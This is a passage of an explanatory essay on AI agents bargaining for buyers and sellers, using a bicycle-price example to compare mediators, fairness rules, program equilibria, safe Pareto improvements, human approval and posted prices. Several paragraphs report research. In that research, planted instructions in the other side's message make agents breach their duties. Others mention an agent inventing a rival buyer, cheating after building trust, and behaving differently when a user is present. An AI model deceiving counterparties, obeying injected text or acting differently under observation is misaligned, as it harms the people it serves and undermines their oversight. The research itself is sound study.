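*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* also cites the explanation that established exchanges haven't adopted batch auctions because they make money by selling speed. Trading firms pay to place their computers next to the exchange's and to receive its data sooner. An exchange that ended the race for speed would lose that income.

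### How far does the comparison with bargaining go?

An advantage in bargaining, as in trading, is worth less once the other side has it too. Sellers in the tournament of five models gained less from switching to o3 when the buyer also switched. A principal may therefore have to keep paying for better agents just to maintain its share of the gains.

But speed matters much less when only two sides are talking. Nobody else can buy the bicycle during a private negotiation, so an agent that replies in a millisecond has no real advantage over one that takes a minute, and spending on speed would be pointless for both principals.

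Speed matters again when several agents compete for the same deal. Suppose a seller lists the bicycle for $60 without realizing that similar ones have started selling for $90. Buyers' agents that watch new listings will race to accept, and the fastest gets a $30 bargain. If the seller's agent collects offers for an hour instead, the buyers have to outbid each other and the price should rise towards $90. Sellers' agents also have reason to race when a buyer's agent tends to take the first proposal it receives, as many did in Microsoft's simulated market.

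Trading races are also all-or-nothing, so even a microsecond's advantage is valuable. In a negotiation, someone whose agent is slightly worse usually gets a slightly worse price, which is closer to the low-r rows of the contest table. People haggling over bicycles therefore have less reason than trading firms to spend most of their gains on winning.

Large contracts are more likely to start an arms race. An extra percentage point of the bicycle's $40 is worth 40 cents, but a point of a contract with $10 million of gains is worth $100,000. Each company could justify spending tens of thousands of dollars on better models, more practice negotiations and more computing time, and both could still end up with the same split.

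Companies that sell agents could profit whichever side wins, as exchanges do when they sell faster connections to rival traders. If the buyer and seller of an $80 bicycle each buy a $3 upgrade from the same AI company and the upgrades cancel out, the bicycle still sells for $80 and the AI company earns $6.

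## Which rules for the negotiation make the result fairer?

Having a neutral party set a price that the agents can only accept or refuse does the most to stop the better bargainer from getting more. The main drawback is that some worthwhile sales fail. A mediator, or a fairness rule built into both agents, works well if everyone agrees on what the item is worth to each side, but can fail otherwise. Rules about honesty, minimum standards and human approval can prevent some bad deals, but the stronger side keeps its advantage.

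### A mediator who asks for both limits

Suppose a marketplace asks each agent for its principal's limit, keeps the answers secret, and sets the price halfway between them. If the agents truthfully answer $60 and $100, the bicycle sells for $80. The price no longer depends on which agent haggles better, which speaks first, or which principal can wait longer.

The trouble is that each side gains by misstating its limit. Every dollar that the seller's agent adds to its answer raises the price by 50 cents, as long as the sale still goes through:

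| Seller's agent answers | Buyer's agent answers | Price | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $100 | $80 | 50% |
| $80 | $100 | $90 | 75% |
| $60 | $80 | $70 | 25% |
| $85 | $75 | No sale | |

This is the sealed-offer game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, with a mediator collecting the offers. Two perfect players who don't know each other's limits will exaggerate as much as in the original game and lose the same sales. *Used Car Salesbots?* also sets prices at the midpoint of the two offers, but gives the agents several rounds to reach a deal. A better pricing formula could help in some markets, but where Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies, no formula can ensure that every worthwhile sale happens.

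The mediators in *Who Should Know What?* did very well when they had exact values, but the researchers supplied those values, so the agents had no chance to lie. The experiment shows that a model can find good deals from honest information, but it didn't test whether agents would give a mediator honest information.

The mediator can only partly check the answers. A seller can show a $60 trade-in offer, and a buyer can show that a shop sells the same bicycle for $84, but no document proves that the bicycle is worth $100 to the buyer. Xie distinguishes several things that a proof can establish, including what a principal authorized, which data an agent used, and whether the agent followed its stated rule, but none of these establishes what an item is worth to someone.

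Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses signed records of what a user has authorized. A buyer who would pay up to $100 can sign an authorization for $80. The mediator can then confirm that the agent reported its instructions truthfully, but the limit it receives is still $20 below the buyer's real one.

### The same fairness rule in both agents

The two sides could instead give their agents the same fairness rule. But the agents can still miss a sale, as in the earlier example from Xie's model, if the seller's agent thinks the buyer would pay $100 and the buyer's agent thinks $84.

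Let S be the seller's agent's estimate of what the bicycle is worth to the buyer, and B the buyer's agent's estimate. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the gains, and the buyer insists on a share σ. Xie sets the seller's cost at zero, but with a known limit of $60, the rules become:

seller's asking price = 60 + (1 − η) × (S − 60)

buyer's highest price = 60 + (1 − σ) × (B − 60)

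Here is what happens if both shares are one half:

| S | B | Seller asks | Buyer will pay up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $80 | $80 | Sale at $80 |
| $100 | $84 | $80 | $72 | No sale |
| $84 | $100 | $72 | $80 | Sale at $72 |
| $101 | $100 | $80.50 | $80 | No sale |

When the shares are equal, a sale fails if the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's, even by one dollar. If the estimates always differ and either is equally likely to be higher, half of the sales fail. When a sale does happen, the buyer gets more than half of the gains by the buyer's own estimate, so a rule that seems neutral favors buyers.

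The buyer could accept a smaller share, but in the second row it would have to settle for a sixth of its estimated gains. The agents could also agree on one public estimate, such as recent prices for similar bicycles. That would prevent the disagreement, although an average market price can be a poor guide to what a particular buyer would pay.

A less rigid rule would save some of these sales. In the second row, the buyer's agent thinks $72 is fair, which would give the seller $12. The agent could accept the $80 offer, which gives the seller $20, with a probability just under 60%. The seller would then average slightly less than $12 by asking for $80, so it would do better to ask for $72 if that would certainly get a sale. An honest disagreement about the fair price would stop about two sales in five instead of all of them. For this to work, the seller has to know that the agent will really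 refuse that often, and the agent has to know the seller's limit to calculate the probability.

Proof that the seller followed its rule wouldn't save the sale in the second row, because the buyer's agent would still value the bicycle at $84. Evidence about the bicycle itself might save it by persuading the buyer to pay more. Xie therefore warns that verification can help a seller extract money from the buyer as well as build trust.

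Being able to prove restraint may also change the instructions that principals give. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a seller who can't prove restraint keeps the freedom to charge more, and the buyer's agent insists on 25% of the item's estimated value. When proof is available, the seller commits to the lower price and the buyer's minimum falls to 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of verification. This mathematical result rests on one set of assumptions and doesn't guarantee that real buyers would do better.

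All of this assumes the two agents agree on what "fair" means. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* argues that agents trained to cooperate can fail when several cooperative outcomes exist and each side prefers a different one. When the marketplace capped the bicycle's price at $84, Nash's rule gave $80 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave $75. If the seller's agent used Nash's rule and the buyer's agent used Kalai and Smorodinsky's, each could reject the other's offer as unfair. The paper proposes agents that can adapt to different norms. That would help them agree, but the more adaptable side may repeatedly end up with the norm that favors the other.

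Training a model to follow a fairness rule may not work reliably, either. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites work in which training a model to maximize its own reward destroyed the balance between the two sides. It concludes that a separate mechanism has to enforce fairness during the negotiation, whatever the model learned in training. Such a mechanism could block a $95 sale, but it would need both sides' limits to identify the sale as unfair.

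### Agents that can read each other's programs

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens when players submit programs that can read each other before acting. This can solve some of the problems that bargainers create for themselves. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a $3 upgrade in place of the $3 agent. By default both sides buy one, and each ends up with $17 instead of $20. If their programs can read each other, both sides can submit this one:

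*If the other program is identical to this one, don't buy the upgrade. Otherwise, buy it.*

If both sides submit this program, neither buys the upgrade and each keeps $20. If the buyer submits a different program to get the upgrade, the seller gets it too, and the buyer ends up with only $17. Neither side can gain by changing its program alone, so this is a *program equilibrium*.

The same method can enforce a fair price. Both sides submit a program that trades the bicycle for $80 if the other program is identical and refuses to trade otherwise. But the method works equally well for any price from $60 to $100. At $99, for example, the buyer still has no reason to change the program, because doing so would lose the deal and the $1 gain.

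*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a general limit of such results. With suitable commitments, players can reach any possible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee alone. Readable programs therefore make many more agreements enforceable, including the fair one, but the two sides still have to choose among them.

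There are also practical problems. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that another agent can't understand just by reading them. Requiring identical programs is fragile, since an extra space would count as a difference. An agent whose program contains its principal's limit would reveal that limit to the other side.

### Improving on whatever would have happened

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the rules that leaves nobody worse off, and can leave someone better off, however the original negotiation would have ended. Using one doesn't require deciding which agreement is fair. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies such changes for players who send representatives and trust their skill. The players coordinate on new instructions without having to predict how their representatives would otherwise have played.

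Suppose two agents haggle over the bicycle for a week, at a cost of $5 to each principal. In the end each agent either holds firm or gives way. The price is $90 if only the seller's agent holds firm, $70 if only the buyer's does, and $80 if both give way. If both hold firm, there is no sale.

The principals could agree to skip the week. Each agent writes down "firm" or "give way", they reveal their answers together, and a binding contract sets the result:

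| Agents' choices | Gains after a week of haggling (seller, buyer) | Result under the contract | Gains under the contract (seller, buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firm | −$5, −$5 | A coin toss decides whether they trade at $80 | $10, $10 on average |
| Only the seller's agent firm | $25, $5 | They trade at $85 | $25, $15 |
| Only the buyer's agent firm | $5, $25 | They trade at $75 | $15, $25 |
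| Both give way | $15, $15 | They trade at $80 | $20, $20 |

Neither principal does worse in any row. Each new gain is $12.50 plus half the old one, so an agent that maximizes its average gain has no reason to change its choice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the same technique in their example, where two players risk a damaging clash.

The contract helps both sides, but it can still leave them with unequal shares of the gains. If the buyer's agent always gives way, the bicycle sells for $85 and the buyer gets 37.5% of the gains. A simpler contract that always sets the price at $80 would be fairer, but it isn't a safe improvement. A seller who expects the buyer's agent to give way would expect $25 from haggling and only $20 from the contract, so would refuse to sign.

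There can also be more than one safe improvement. The principals could skip the week but keep the original prices, which would add $5 to every gain in the table. A seller who expects to win would prefer that version, because it would pay $30 instead of $25. The buyer would prefer the version in the table, which pays $15 instead of $10. The buyer and seller would then have to bargain over which contract to use.

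*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies safe Pareto improvements to programs that can read each other's code. The programs keep their usual demands but renegotiate if those demands clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that people can verify afterwards, which may be more realistic than reading an agent's program in advance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players also commit to paying each other made safe improvements substantially more common in randomly generated games.

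These results assume that players play two games with the same structure the same way, but language models might not. An agent that holds firm through a week of messages might give way when it has to write down one word, and its principal could then do worse under the contract than by haggling. Researchers could test this fairly easily by having the same models play both versions.

### What should an agent be allowed to do?

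AI companies could also limit how their agents bargain. Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which summarizes an October 2026 report in the *Financial Times*. The company is asking law firms how to balance a client's interests against a fair outcome. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how to make it skeptical of the other agent without being paranoid.

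Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The *Financial Times* got these details from people familiar with the company's work, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company hasn't announced any final rules, so we can't yet judge their effect.

A rule against inventing facts could keep one side from losing money to a lie. Under the outside option principle, a second buyer's offer of $85 raises the bicycle's price from $80 to $85. If the seller's agent invents that buyer and the buyer's agent believes it, the real buyer pays $5 more. A ban would prevent this, but the seller could still hold out for a higher price if they can wait and the buyer can't.

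Both sides also need to follow the norm. A buyer whose agent is honest and trusting may do worse than before against an agent from a company without such rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a principal can promise fair dealing and still break the promise, because the agent decides during the negotiation what "fair" requires. An agent might also behave well in many small deals to build trust and then cheat in a large one, which a short test wouldn't catch.

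### A minimum standard for consumers' agents

A minimum standard could require agents to respect the duties that *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests, such as staying within their authority, protecting the user's privacy and getting consent. These duties arise because someone who delegates a negotiation gives the agent authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome.

The researchers tested 17 open-weight models. Of the agreements these models reached, 48% breached at least one duty, and rates of "faithful success" ranged from 6% to 75%. On average, planting an instruction in the other side's message was the most effective way to make an agent fail, though this wasn't true of nine of the models. A regulator who looked only at deal rates and prices would miss these failures.

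A standard based on this kind of test would protect users from the worst agents but do less about differences in skill. An agent can keep every secret, stay within its limit, and still pay $95 for a bicycle that a better agent would have bought for $80.

Requiring each side to disclose which model it is using would let a buyer with a weak agent switch before the talks began, but it would also let a seller rehearse against that exact model. A marketplace could reduce this problem by disclosing only whether the two agents had performed similarly in tests. There seems to be no detailed proposal to require disclosure of the models. The closest are the credentials that Kapoor and colleagues and Chan and colleagues suggested for matching agents of similar capability.

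Standards for agents also don't help if the other side refuses to deal with an agent. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, points out that a car dealer controls which prices it discloses and how it communicates, so a buyer with an excellent agent may still be at a disadvantage. In an interview with the head of CarEdge, a company that negotiates car purchases with AI, Kern asks whether businesses should be allowed to refuse. CarEdge would benefit if businesses had to deal with agents, but so would its customers.

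### Asking a human before the deal binds

Requiring the principal to approve every deal would catch some of the mistakes described earlier. A buyer who sees that the agent has chosen a racing bicycle will remember the child seat. Approval would also stop purchases over budget.

It is much less useful for judging whether a price is fair. The buyer sees an offer of $82 but doesn't learn that the seller would have accepted $60, or that another seller asked $78. Participants in Project Deal saw far more than that and still rated the weaker model's deals as fair.

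Approval can also become a bargaining tactic. Suppose the agents settle on $80, but only the buyer has the right to reject the deal. The buyer can refuse, offer $75, and blame the agent for going too high. The seller may accept because starting again would cost more than $5. Giving both principals the same right removes this imbalance but adds another chance for delay.

Xie suggests that the principal set a hard limit, let the agent accept clearly good deals, and require approval only when the uncertain amount exceeds the loss from delay. Suppose a buyer expects to gain $20, and waiting a day for approval reduces that gain by 4%. Asking then costs 80 cents, so the agent should ask only if the buyer's answer is expected to save more than that. An agent buying a factory for a company should ask far more often than one buying a bicycle for an individual.

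*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents dividing books, hats and balls negotiate differently when a user is present. Tests of agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when people have to approve their deals.

### Prices that nobody can haggle over

A posted price avoids many of these problems because there is nothing to negotiate. If the seller fixes the price of the bicycle at $80, the buyer's agent doesn't need charm, patience or a good opening offer. A buyer who needs the bicycle for a new job on Monday pays the same as one who can wait until spring.

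The result depends heavily on who chooses the price. Suppose everyone knows that the seller will accept $60, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from $60 to $100. Here are three prices that someone could post:

| Posted price | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 100% | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| $73.33 | 67% | $8.89 | $8.89 | $17.78 |
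| $80 | 50% | $10 | $5 | $15 |

A seller who sets the price will post $80, which is best for the seller but loses a quarter of the possible gains. A neutral marketplace could post $73.33, which gives both sides the same average gain and loses only a ninth.

A price of $60 completes every worthwhile sale, but the seller gains nothing. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) uses a similar example to show that honesty, fairness and the largest possible gains can conflict. Rules that complete every worthwhile sale and keep the buyer honest have to let the buyer pay only the seller's limit.

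Even if buyers and sellers gain equally on average, their gains can differ in a single deal. At a price of $73.33, a buyer with a $100 limit gains twice as much as the seller, while a buyer with a $75 limit gains $1.67. The price doesn't depend on what an individual buyer says, so neither lying nor using a better bargaining agent helps the buyer.

The marketplace still has to find the right price. In *Fair Online Bilateral Trade*, Bachoc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied a platform that posts prices to one pair of traders after another and learns only whether each side accepted. They scored each sale by the smaller of the two traders' gains. For the original bicycle, prices of $61 and $80 both produce a total gain of $40, but the first scores $1 and the second $20. They proved that a program designed to maximize total gains can do badly by this measure, so getting fair prices requires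 a program designed for that goal.

A single public price also prevents the seller from charging each buyer as much as they will pay. The ten bicycle buyers in the earlier example gained more in total from a single price, although three of them couldn't afford it. A shop can partly undo this protection with selective discounts. Shops can also keep posted prices high through tacit collusion, so buyers still need competition between sellers.

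Posted prices work better for bicycles and groceries than for complicated contracts. A tenant might accept a higher rent in return for moving in early, and a fixed list of terms could leave out that option. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* argues that auctions and other established market rules could provide what today's technical standards for agents lack. But batch auctions work best when many people trade similar things, which isn't the case for most flats or jobs.

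The rules also need someone neutral to enforce them. Without one, a supermarket can post the price it will pay for carrots and refuse to discuss it, which makes the farmer's bargaining agent useless. If the farmer has nowhere else to sell, the supermarket can set that price just above the least the farmer will accept.
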